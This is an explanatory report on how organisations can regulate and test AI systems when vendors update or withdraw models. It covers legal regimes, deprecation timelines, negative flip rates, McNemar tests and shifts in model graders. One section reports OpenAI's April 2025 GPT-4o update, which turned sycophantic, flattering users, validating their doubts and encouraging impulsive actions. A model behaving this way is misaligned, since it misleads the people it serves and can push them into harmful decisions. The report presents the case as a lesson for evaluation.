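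None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, such as benefits and policing. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems, such as OxRec, comply. A company's older system comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly after the new start date. A model swap could therefore bring an old system under the Act for the first time, which gives its owner a reason to describe the swap as minor.

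### Medical devices and changes planned in advance

US medical device law has a more developed procedure. The manufacturer of a typical AI device needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The manufacturer also needs new clearance for any later change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in its intended use. It initially decides whether a change needs new clearance and records its reasons.

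This would be slow for software that improves every few months, so since the end of 2022 the law has allowed the FDA to authorize a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer should describe the specific changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans and expects to retrain it for new types of scanner. Its plan for these updates might require every new version to detect at least as many strokes as the current version, with no more false alarms, on a set of scans kept out of training. The company can release a new version under the plan, without another FDA clearance, only if it meets these conditions. This gives the regression test legal force and gives the company a commercial reason to keep the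 suite working.

| | High-impact AI in US agencies | High-risk AI in the EU | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that calls for a new check | One that makes earlier evaluations misleading | An unplanned one that affects compliance, or a new purpose | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use |
| Who judges the change first | The agency | The provider | The manufacturer |
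| Next step | The agency's own reassessment | New conformity assessment, usually by the provider | New FDA clearance |
| Way to clear changes in advance | None specified | Description in the original assessment | Plan authorized by the FDA |
| Start | April 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Already in force |

The device procedure would be hard to copy for a chatbot on a rented model. A device manufacturer usually controls the software it updates and can describe the next change in detail, whereas the benefits office knows only that its vendor will eventually replace the model. The office could write the testing half of such a plan (which cases to run and which scores to require), but it would need the vendor to keep the old model available until the new one passed. The procedure also applies to manufacturers rather than hospitals, so it does not require a hospital to check that an updated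 device still works on its own patients.

### Does existing law already support continuing evaluation?

Ho and colleagues argue that US agencies already have the authority and much of the legal framework to evaluate AI throughout its use. Under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, agencies must set goals, compare results with them and explain shortfalls. Under the Evidence Act of 2018, they must plan how to evaluate their programs. Procurement law lets the government inspect and test what it buys, and requires contractors to keep evidence that their work meets the contract's quality requirements. The OMB memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 are more specific, but a new administration can withdraw them without asking Congress, so a duty set by legislation would be more durable.

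The researchers acknowledge that agencies have made little use of these powers for AI. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications that affected people's rights in 2024, including facial recognition, but its 2025 evaluation plan did not mention AI. Neither did the latest plans of seven other agencies. In a budget document for software that identifies suspicious travelers and cargo, the department reported beating all its targets. The targets included uptime and the value of seized drugs, but not the software's error rate.

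Two of the three bodies of law also use "evaluation" mainly in the older sense of assessing a program. Ho and colleagues give the example of a randomized trial of generative AI in Colorado's benefits administration. Reviewers liked the tool, and its results looked better than historical ones, but it did not save time compared with a control group. The trial is valuable for deciding whether to buy the tool, but someone would have to repeat the measurement to show whether the tool works as well after its model changes.

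Procurement law comes closest to supporting regression tests, and GAO's findings provide a partial check on this argument. USAi supports it, since GSA is testing models repeatedly without waiting for new legislation. Maven shows that the right to check a product against the contract's requirements is of little use if the contract has none. FEMA's planning tool is a more direct problem for the argument. Ho and colleagues conclude that procurement law puts the burden of proof on AI vendors, but FEMA's officials did not believe they could make their vendor test anything after the award. In practice, the burden seems to fall on the vendor only when the agency has written it into the contract.

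The procurement rules are also changing. Ho and colleagues cite the long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases. In April 2025, the president ordered a rewrite that would remove most provisions not required by law. GAO notes that most agencies now use interim replacements for the old text while the formal rewriting continues. The new version may keep the rules on inspection and quality, but if it weakens them, it also weakens the argument that Ho and colleagues base on them. Some purchases fall outside these rules. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies under a separate authority, which leaves officials to negotiate many of the usual protections themselves.

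Agencies also need staff to use their legal authority. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, reported a shortage of technical experts. The Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time evaluation specialists, according to Ho and colleagues. They note that GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences no longer exists but recommend it as a model, because its small staff had completed more than 120 evaluations for agencies across the government since 2015.

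## What changes for the buyer when a vendor updates or withdraws a model?

A buyer without a contractual right to refuse a new model depends on the vendor's decisions. The vendor may change a hosted model without telling anyone, point a general model name at a newer version, or withdraw a version and force its users to move. The buyer may also switch to another vendor. The buyer may have anywhere from no time to many months to test the new model.

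| Event | Notice to the buyer | Can the buyer run old and new side by side? | Time to test before users see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent update | None | No, but it can compare new answers with saved ones | None |
| General name moves to a new snapshot | Easy to miss, because the buyer's own settings stay the same | Yes, while the vendor still offers the old snapshot | None for buyers who use the general name |
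| Scheduled withdrawal | Usually between two weeks and six months | Usually, until the withdrawal date | The notice period, or longer if the replacement is already out |
| Change of vendor | Depends on who decides and why | Yes, while the buyer has access to both | Until access to the old model ends |

### Silent updates

In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The software news site InfoQ (2025) describes the three faults that Anthropic eventually found in the systems that run the models. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31. A server misconfiguration corrupted some answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between August 25 and 28, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2. A compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

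The 16% applies to one model in one hour, and an affected request did not necessarily get a wrong answer. If the hypothetical benefits office had run its 200 test cases in that hour, the routing error would have affected about 32 of them on average. At another time of day, it might have affected very few. A failed case could also have passed on a second try, which would look like the model's ordinary variation.

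A dated model name would not have protected the buyer, because the faults were in the servers and software around the model. Even Anthropic had difficulty finding them, because the symptoms differed between platforms and users' reports did not point to a single cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. A buyer with saved results from July could at least have shown that something had changed.

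Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe a possible silent update on a much smaller scale. They asked Sonnet 4 for a database function on two consecutive days, and the code passed every test on the first day but failed a test for safe encoding on the second. They suspect an unannounced change to the infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times and saw outputs from other unchanged prompts pass in one run and fail in the next, so chance could easily explain the result.

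Vendors also change models deliberately without renaming them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

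OpenAI's prepared tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched. None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce subtle updates too, and to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior.

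An organization whose staff used ChatGPT that weekend had to wait for OpenAI to restore the old version. Its own tests might have missed the problem. The benefits office's test cases ask neutral questions, such as how much a family of four can get, and a sycophantic model can answer those correctly. The fault appears when a claimant states a mistaken belief, for example that they don't need to report a new job, so without a case like that, every result could match the baseline.

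### A general name that moves to a new version

Vendors often give each snapshot of a model its own dated name and also offer a general name that points to one of the snapshots. For example, gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 was the October 2025 snapshot of an OpenAI voice model, and OpenAI later pointed the general name, gpt-realtime-mini, to a December snapshot. A buyer who uses the general name gets the new snapshot without changing anything, while one who uses the dated name keeps the old snapshot until OpenAI withdraws it.

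Using the dated name therefore gives the buyer time to test, and usually takes one change to a setting. But an undated name does not always switch to a newer version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists claude-opus-4-5 as another name for the dated version, so buyers need to check how each vendor uses its names.

Microsoft Foundry, a service for renting models, gives customers three upgrade settings for standard deployments. The model can upgrade when Microsoft chooses a new default version, upgrade only when the old version retires, or never upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working on the retirement date. If a benefits office using the last setting misses that date, it loses its assistant, but claimants never get answers from an untested model. An outage may be the better failure because staff will notice it the same day, whereas they may not notice a wrong payment amount for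 months.

The best-known dispute about changes between versions dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared GPT-4's behavior in March and June. Chishti and colleagues, recounting the study, say the share of GPT-4's programs that could run directly fell from 52% to 10% without a version change. But OpenAI had given the versions separate dated names, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, so a customer who used the March name could have kept the March model for the time being.

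Critics also disputed the scoring. A program counted as directly executable only if the model's answer ran unedited. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, so correct programs could fail. The critics argued that the model's behavior had changed and that its ability to program might not have declined. The marks matter to a buyer whose software runs the answer automatically, but not to one whose programmers copy the code from a chat window.

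### How much notice do vendors give before a withdrawal?

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws a publicly released model, and recently it has given little more than that. On November 23, 2026, it announced that it would withdraw Opus 4.5 on January 22, 60 days later. It also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, roughly a year after release.

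OpenAI promises more notice, at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants. Models labeled as previews may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance problems can shorten any of these periods. Yet on October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, until January 14, and published no reason alongside the dates. The six-month minimum was already in a version of the same list from the summer, OpenAI's *Deprecations*. A buyer who needs six months should ask for it in the contract.

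The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In the summer, OpenAI advised users of GPT-5 to move to gpt-5.6-sol by December 11. By late autumn it recommended gpt-6.1-sol instead, with the same deadline. A team that had already tested gpt-5.6-sol could still use it, because OpenAI had not scheduled it for withdrawal. But that team would probably have to move again sooner than one that switched to gpt-6.1-sol.

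Microsoft normally sets a model's retirement date 18 months ahead, at launch, and grants no extensions. It names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might be outdated by the time customers switched. Most customers can start testing the replacement about 90 days before the old model retires. Those who pay for reserved capacity may have only about 30 days to test it in their own region. Microsoft's government clouds typically offer one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap between versions, so public agencies may have the least time to test.

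Buyers who get a model through another company may lose access to it before the developer withdraws it. Anthropic withdrew Opus 4 from its own service on June 15, 2026, but the data company Snowflake planned to drop it on May 1, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. DigitalOcean, which rents out computing capacity, sends its first notice 14 days before a model's retirement. GitHub gave users of Copilot, its coding assistant, 25 days' notice in *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026), although OpenAI kept selling the model to developers for months afterward.

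ChatGPT users have had even less warning. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT without advance notice (Willison, 2025). It soon restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later. It said business, enterprise and education customers could keep using the model until April 3, but only in custom versions of ChatGPT they had set up for particular tasks.

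| Where the buyer gets the model | Notice before withdrawal | Policy or actual case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for developers | 6 months | Policy for generally available models |
| OpenAI, for developers | 92 days | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, October 2026 |
| Anthropic, for developers | 60 days | Policy, and the case of Opus 4.5 |
| Microsoft Foundry | A reminder at least 60 days before a date set at launch | Policy for generally available models |
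| GitHub Copilot | 25 days | GPT-4.1, May 2026 |
| ChatGPT | 15 days | GPT-4o, January 2026 |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | Policy |

Even 14 days' notice is enough to run the benefits office's suite once, because a caseworker can grade all 200 answers in a day. The office is more likely to run out of time if the new model fails, because developers then have to find the cause, change the prompt and run the suite again, perhaps several times. The warning may also not reach the people who do the testing, because Microsoft emails it to the owner of the subscription, who may be an accounts manager.

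### How a product and its tests become fitted to one model

When a model makes a mistake, developers usually add an instruction to the prompt to prevent it, and keep the instruction if the scores improve. After many rounds, the prompt contains corrections for one model's habits. Suppose the benefits office's first model kept leaving out exceptions, so the developers told it to list every exception. A new model that would have mentioned the important ones without this instruction may now list a dozen and make the answer hard to find.

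The code around the model also comes to rely on the model's usual output. If the assistant returns its answer in a fixed format, such as JSON, other software can pick out the payment amount and display it in large type. A new model may put the same information in a slightly different structure, which the software can't read.

Chishti and colleagues saw several such changes when they gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of descriptive data. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. Database and login functions stayed stable across models, but results varied more on tasks that required structured output. The test was small, and the researchers ran it by hand through the chat website, where they could not specify the exact model version, so it shows what kinds of change occur but not how often.

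A swap can fail before the new model produces any output. In October 2026, Anthropic removed temperature and two other settings that control the randomness of a model's answers from the newest version of its interface for developers, so a request that still includes one of them gets an error message. Kore.ai, which sells a platform for building AI assistants, told customers in *Action Required* to rename a setting called max_tokens when they moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. These faults are easy to find and fix, but a repaired request can still produce a wrong answer.

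A new model may also refuse different requests or word its refusals differently. In Chishti and colleagues' test, Haiku 3.5 generated a piece of structured data that three newer models left empty because of security concerns. A product may depend on the exact wording of a refusal. If the benefits office's software passes a conversation to a caseworker only when the answer contains "I can't help with that", it will miss a new model's "That's a question for your local office", and the claimant will get no help.

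The graders are often fitted to the old model too. A rule that looks for the phrase "within 10 days", because the old model always put the deadline that way, will fail a new model that writes "no later than 10 days after the change", although both answers are right. A model used as a grader is harder to check. The office tested it only against an expert's verdicts on the old model's answers, so nobody knows whether it will recognize a new model's different mistakes.

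The grader may also run on a model that the vendor withdraws. The office then has a baseline from the old grader and new results from a different one, and can't tell whether the product or the grading has changed. The new grader can score the old answers too if the office saved their full text. If it saved only passes and fails, it has to generate the answers again while the model that produced them is still available. If the old grader ran at a temperature of zero to keep its verdicts consistent, its requests may fail on the new model, which can break the suite even if the product never used that setting.

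In *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports testing how often voice models turned spoken commands into correct instructions for software. The old model, gpt-realtime, succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases. Its successor gpt-realtime-1.5 succeeded in about 75%, and gpt-realtime-2 in only 0% to 20%. The newest model also took up to 14 seconds to respond, partly because it spoke and reasoned before acting. These figures come from one person's private test set. Such a large drop suggests that the prompts and tool descriptions suited the old model very closely. Rewriting them might recover much of the loss, but the product stays broken until someone does.

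### Regressions in models that write code

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compares old and new models more systematically. The paper's tool gives the same programming tasks to a model in use and a possible replacement, then compares the Python code they write. The tasks come from two public benchmarks, one with algorithmic problems and one closer to everyday software work. The tool runs each program against unit tests to see whether it works, scans it for problems such as syntax errors and duplicated code, and measures how efficiently it runs.

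The researchers examined three kinds of change. A developer may fine-tune a model (train it further on specialized data) or merge it with another by combining their parameters, and a vendor may release a new model.

| Change | Largest regression reported |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on other programming languages | Syntax errors, up to 12% |
| Merging with a general-purpose model | Correctness, up to 18% |
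| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | Missing imports and declarations, up to 50% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini | Running time of the code, up to 80% |

These are the worst results, so a typical change would probably do less damage. GPT-4o mini is also a smaller, cheaper model rather than GPT-4o's successor, and all these models are now several generations old, so the numbers are of little use to a buyer choosing a model today. The comparison of GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o is still useful, because GPT-4o was more capable overall but more often failed to load the software libraries its code needed. A programmer can fix a missing import in seconds, but a system that runs the code automatically will fail.

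Readability and ease of maintenance changed little in the comparisons, so Abbassi and colleagues advise teams to focus on correctness, errors and speed before adopting a new model. Their study covers only Python, and neither benchmark contains a buyer's own prompts and documents, so a good result would not replace a test of the product.

### Running the old and new models together

One of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models in service alongside new ones, because a newer model, even a more capable one, can break a workflow fitted to an older one. Half of the teams used several models, but often for other reasons, such as lower costs. Pan and colleagues identify only this team as keeping old models because of upgrade problems.

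This arrangement lets a team move one task at a time, as each passes its tests. But the team has to maintain two sets of prompts and two baselines, and it can keep the old model only until the vendor withdraws it. Fine-tuned models are harder to replace because the team has to repeat the training on the new model. Several interviewed teams gave this as a reason to rely on prompts instead. OpenAI withdraws fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from. From January 6, 2027, its existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform.

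Other buyers need both models only for a comparison. OpenAI recommends sending representative requests to the old and new models and comparing their answers, speed and cost before switching. The benefits office could go further and send a copy of every real question to the new model for a week, while claimants still see only the old model's answers. It would have to pay for both models, but would learn how the new one answers questions that its 200 cases don't cover.

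Access rules can prevent a buyer from testing the old model or its replacement. Twelve months after a model's launch, Microsoft stops offering it to subscriptions that have never used it, even if another subscription in the same organization has, so an office that then sets up a separate subscription for testing can't run the old model there. In March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1, which had not previously been available in that deployment type. Customers could have tested GPT-5.1 through Microsoft's global service, but that service may process data in other regions, so an office that had to keep its data in one region might have been unable to use it.

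### When the replacement fails

In *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a company that runs telephone assistants in Romanian says it tested a replacement model and found it unacceptable. The company had chosen gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 after what it describes as thousands of hours of testing and development. OpenAI planned to withdraw that snapshot on July 23, 2026, and at first listed gpt-realtime-mini as the substitute. In the company's tests, the substitute told a patient that a clinic had a neurology department, although the clinic's data mentioned none.

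The company asked for more time with the old snapshot or help with the move. It said that a larger OpenAI model cost about three times as much, a price its customers would not pay, and that OpenAI's support and sales staff never answered. It was considering changing vendors. Three days before the old snapshot's withdrawal, OpenAI announced that it would also withdraw gpt-realtime-mini in January 2027. A customer who had followed the original advice would have to move twice in six months.

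This account comes from one side of a commercial dispute, and the company offered to share its transcripts but did not post them. If it is accurate, the evaluation worked, but the company had no good option: it could accept a worse model, pay much more, or start again with another vendor. Switching vendors would raise all the problems of fit at once and probably make them worse, because the new models would behave differently and the interface would have different settings. The company would also need test cases and saved answers that it could use outside OpenAI's systems.

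OpenAI's customers had to move some of their tests as well. The company used to offer a platform for storing and running evaluation suites. On June 3, 2026, it announced that existing suites would become read-only on October 31 and the platform would shut down on November 30. It directed users to another tool, Promptfoo. In the guide that announces the closure, OpenAI calls evaluations "an essential component to building reliable applications", especially when a customer changes models.

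Users of GPT-4o learned on October 14 that they would have to replace the model, 17 days before evaluation suites on OpenAI's platform became read-only. In *Deprecation notice*, a customer trying to transfer a suite to Promptfoo reports that they could not find the export button described in OpenAI's guide. Some teams may have lost a working suite this way without deciding to stop testing, though OpenAI has not published how many customers moved theirs. A team that keeps its cases, graders and results in ordinary files can run them with another tool.

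### Should a buyer update early or stay on the old model?

Staying on a dated snapshot keeps earlier test results relevant for longer and avoids the work of adapting prompts and graders to a new model that may be no better for the task. But the results still go out of date as documents and users change. Faults in the vendor's infrastructure can also affect old models, as the compiler bug did when Haiku 3.5 was almost a year old.

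A buyer can delay switching models only until the vendor withdraws the old one. Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4.5 about 14 months after its release, and Opus 4.5 will last about as long. Even a team that adopts such a model on the day of its release has to switch roughly once a year. If the benefits office launched its assistant on Opus 4.5 in the spring of 2026, it would have less than a year before it first had to switch.

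A buyer who waits until the deadline also faces a bigger change. OpenAI recommends that users of GPT-4o's 2024 snapshots move to gpt-6-luna, skipping everything released in between. The newer model will probably be more capable, but more of the buyer's prompts and graders are likely to need work at the same time, which makes each fault harder to trace. Updating more often makes each change smaller but requires more rounds of testing, so a team without the staff for them may be safer with one well-tested move a year.

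A buyer can also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. It can then keep the model unchanged for as long as it likes, but has to pay for the hardware and maintain the system. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, and only three used open models, mainly to save money at high volume or because rules prevented them from sharing data. If a buyer rents an open model from a host, the host can still withdraw it. Snowflake, for example, planned to drop two of OpenAI's open models on the same day as Opus 4, although customers could still run the same weights elsewhere.

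For most buyers of hosted models, the best time to switch is after the new model has passed their tests but well before the vendor withdraws the old one. OpenAI needed about two days of real use to recognize the fault in its April 2025 update, and it could undo the change because it still had the previous version. A buyer who switches a month before the deadline can also go back if a fault appears in use, which is no longer possible for a buyer who switches on the last day.

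## How can a team tell whether a new model has made its system worse?

A team that has to replace its model should run the same test cases on the old model and the new one, then read every answer that went from right to wrong. A higher total score is weak evidence that the new model is safe to use, because the model may be better on most topics and much worse on one. Small suites also miss rare faults, and if a language model does the grading, the grader may have changed too.

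### A better total with worse answers on payments

Suppose the vendor is withdrawing the model used by the hypothetical benefits office. Staff have updated their 200 test cases for the October 2026 payment rates and rerun them on the old model. The old model passes 180, including 37 of the 40 about payments, so it still meets the office's pass marks of 180 overall and 36 on payments. The vendor's recommended replacement passes 184.

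| | Payments | Other topics | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Old model passes | 37 | 143 | 180 |
| New model passes | 30 | 154 | 184 |
| Negative flips (right to wrong) | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Positive flips (wrong to right) | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Both models right | 29 | 137 | 166 |
| Both models wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The change in the pass rate depends only on the flips:

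change = (positive flips − negative flips) ÷ number of cases

For the whole suite, the change is (18 − 14) ÷ 200, a gain of 2 percentage points. For payments, it is (1 − 8) ÷ 40, a loss of 17.5 points. The new model gained a net 11 cases on other topics and lost a net seven on payments, so a manager who saw only the totals would approve it. If the payment cases are typical, the assistant would then get one payment question in four wrong, up from about one in 13.

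Researchers summarize such losses as a negative flip rate, but some use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the problem in computer vision, divides by all cases, which gives the new model a rate of 7% (14 of 200). Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old model passed, which gives 7.8% (14 of 180). On payments, the two rates are 20% and 22%.

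Real updates also produce flips in both directions. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in language models after even slight changes to their training. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the overall improvement was smaller, so a modest overall gain doesn't mean the new model behaves much like the old one.

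Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of Qwen the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. By Cacioli's measure, performance reliably improved on 306 questions and reliably worsened on 254. Most of these changes were large, typically affecting about nine of a question's ten answers. More law questions got worse than got better, and the same was true of physics questions in a similar comparison of two Llama models. All these models are small by current standards, so the exact shares may not apply to the models most vendors now sell.

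### Could the flips be chance?

Language models vary their answers, so some flips would occur even if the two models were equally good. McNemar's exact test measures how easily chance alone could explain the result. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends it for release decisions that rest on a few flips. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the test to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1. It leaves out cases where both models are right or both are wrong, because those cases don't show which model is better.

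If the models are equally good, a flip is as likely to be positive as negative, like the toss of a coin. Let *n* be the total number of flips and *m* the number in the less common direction. When the two directions are unequal, the p-value is

p = 2 × [C(*n*,0) + C(*n*,1) + … + C(*n*,*m*)] ÷ 2^*n*

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flips out of *n*. For the whole suite, *n* is 32 and *m* is 14, so p is about 0.60. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time. For payments, *n* is 9 and *m* is 1, so p is 2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 512, or about 0.039.

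A p-value of 0.039 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the office sorts its cases into five categories, and if it tests all five, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 23%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. That lowers it to 0.01, which the payment result does not meet. *Signs of Struggle* (2025) applies the same correction to McNemar tests of three text classifiers, with a threshold of about 0.017.

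With so few flips, a single case can decide whether the result is significant. If the new model had not fixed its one payment case, the remaining eight flips would all be negative and p would be 0.008, low enough to stay significant after the correction. If it had broken four payment cases and fixed none, the pass rate would have fallen by ten points, but p would be 0.125. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports a 14.3-point gap (p = 0.39) between two models on questions with incomplete background information. A high p-value on a small set of cases is poor evidence that nothing has got worse.

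The office should still block the new model, because the release gate requires 36 passes on payments and the new model has 30. McNemar's test helps decide whether two models differ, while the gate sets how good the assistant has to be for claimants, regardless of which model it used before. The office chose this pass mark before it saw any results and did not single out payments for having the worst score, so it doesn't need to correct for the other four categories.

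A good model can fall short of a pass mark through bad luck. On 40 randomly chosen payment questions, a system that gets 90% right in the long run would score below 36 about 37% of the time. A score of 35 would justify a second look, preferably under a rule the office had also written in advance. The same system would score 30 or lower only about once in 200 attempts, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the new model's result.

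Someone should read the eight failures before the office rejects the model for good. If the new model writes "$1023" and the grader accepts only "$1,023", the error is in the grading rule, and the office should correct it and regrade both models' answers.

### What 200 cases can miss

If a fault affects a share *q* of all questions, the chance that *n* independent, representative test cases all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For example, 200 cases have about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of missing a fault that affects 1% of questions.

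| | 20 cases | 40 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a fault in 1% of questions | 82% | 67% | 13% |
| Chance of missing a fault in 5% of questions | 36% | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| Chance of missing a fault in 20% of questions | 1% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | 14% | 7.2% | 1.5% |

The last row is the same kind of 95% upper bound as for Ontario's identity checks. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so even a perfect score on 200 cases is consistent with about 150 wrong answers in 10,000. The office would need 299 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that affects 1% of cases.

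The benefits office cannot rely on even these figures, because its staff made up the cases instead of drawing them at random from real questions. The payment cases also resemble one another. If ten of them are about the maximum benefit for households of different sizes, one missing table could make all ten fail, and ten passes would be little more evidence than one. If every case is in English, the suite can't detect a fault in Spanish answers, no matter how many cases it has. OpenAI had a similar gap in April 2025, when none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

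The new model's other failures also make a rare fault harder to notice. A 1% fault would add about two negative flips to a list that already contains 14. A caseworker who spends two minutes on each wrong answer can read the whole list in about half an hour, and may notice that two of the answers share a cause, which no score would show.

Adding test cases chosen to suit the change can help more than adding typical ones. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied programs that language models had repaired after a change to a software interface. A release gate that used only typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that exercised the documented change reduced this to 6.5%. Code is easier to test than advice to claimants, but the office can use the same approach. If the vendor announces that the new model gives shorter answers, staff can add questions whose answers must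 include an exception, such as whether students can claim.

The benefits office can also plant a fault to check that its gate works. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers removed key safety instructions from a system that handles support tickets. They tested the altered system on 60 cases from each of two sets of tickets, and the gate blocked it both times. The gate also blocked a version with a subtler fault, which lowered compliance with the rules by only two points on one of the sets. The office could load last year's payment table into a test copy of its assistant. If the copy still passes the suite, the payment cases don't detect outdated amounts.

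If signals such as the new model's confidence could predict negative flips, a team could find the broken answers without checking them against correct ones. Sheng and Lu tested this across six updates. On general-knowledge questions that the old model had answered correctly, low confidence predicted flips well, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 in the five main updates. But a team that knows which old answers were correct has already done much of the grading. Without that information, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above chance. Other signals did better on code and harder mathematics, but none worked best everywhere, and most require access to a model's internals that hosted services don't provide.

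### Why one run is not enough

Suppose 50 of the office's cases are unreliable, and both models pass each of them nine times out of ten. The chance that the old model passes such a case and the new one fails it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. A single comparison would then show about four or five negative flips and as many positive ones, even though the models are equally reliable on these cases. The office can measure this random variation by running the old model twice and counting the flips between the two runs. If seven payment cases flip between those runs, eight flips with the new model are very little evidence that it is worse.

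Cacioli also compared the results of single runs with those of ten runs. In a single run of each Llama version, 329 questions appeared to have changed, but the repeated runs showed no reliable change for 83 of them (25%). The single runs also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Some of this disagreement may come from the settings, because the models always chose the most likely next word in the single runs but chose more randomly in the repeated runs.

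A team that runs each case several times has to decide what counts as a pass. Song recommends three to five runs and a measure called pass^k, under which a case passes only if all *k* runs succeed. A case that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs. This standard suits rules the system must never break, such as a ban on leaking personal data, where even one failure in five runs is unacceptable. For plain language, the office might accept three good answers out of five. It has to apply the same standard to both models, and can then run McNemar's test on the combined verdicts.

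Song proposes a method but doesn't report an experiment. The one working demonstration doesn't involve a language model, and the example release decision uses made-up numbers. Cacioli found that three runs gave fairly consistent results, but more than half of the questions were always right or always wrong in both versions, which makes results look more consistent regardless of the number of runs. A team with many borderline cases may need more than three runs.

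Repeated runs do not make the suite cover more questions. Five runs of 40 payment cases produce 200 answers to the same 40 questions, so the detection limits for 40 cases still apply.

### When the grader has changed too

A team that uses a language model as a grader will eventually have to replace that model too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common belief that newer graders are stricter. They had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient. The new Gemma may have been slightly stricter, but the evidence was inconclusive. The new Mistral gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal. This problem did not appear when the two Mistral versions graded code reviews, so teams have to check a new grader on their own material.

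Among the hosted models in the same study, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. For 33% of a larger set of proposals, the two versions disagreed about which side of a cutoff the proposal belonged on. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared neighboring sizes of one grader and successive releases of another. Only one of these moves to a larger or newer model made the grader reliably more accurate.

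Teams usually check a new grader by having it score a set of saved answers with human verdicts before it scores anything else. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) explains that because the saved answers never change, any change in their scores must come from the grader and not the product. Li replaced one Gemini grader with another in 60 simulated runs, and the method identified the grader as the cause in all of them. Li also tested the common practice of repeating a standard significance test every time a new result arrives, which raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A team that tests its scores every night at a threshold of 0.05 should expect false alarms too.

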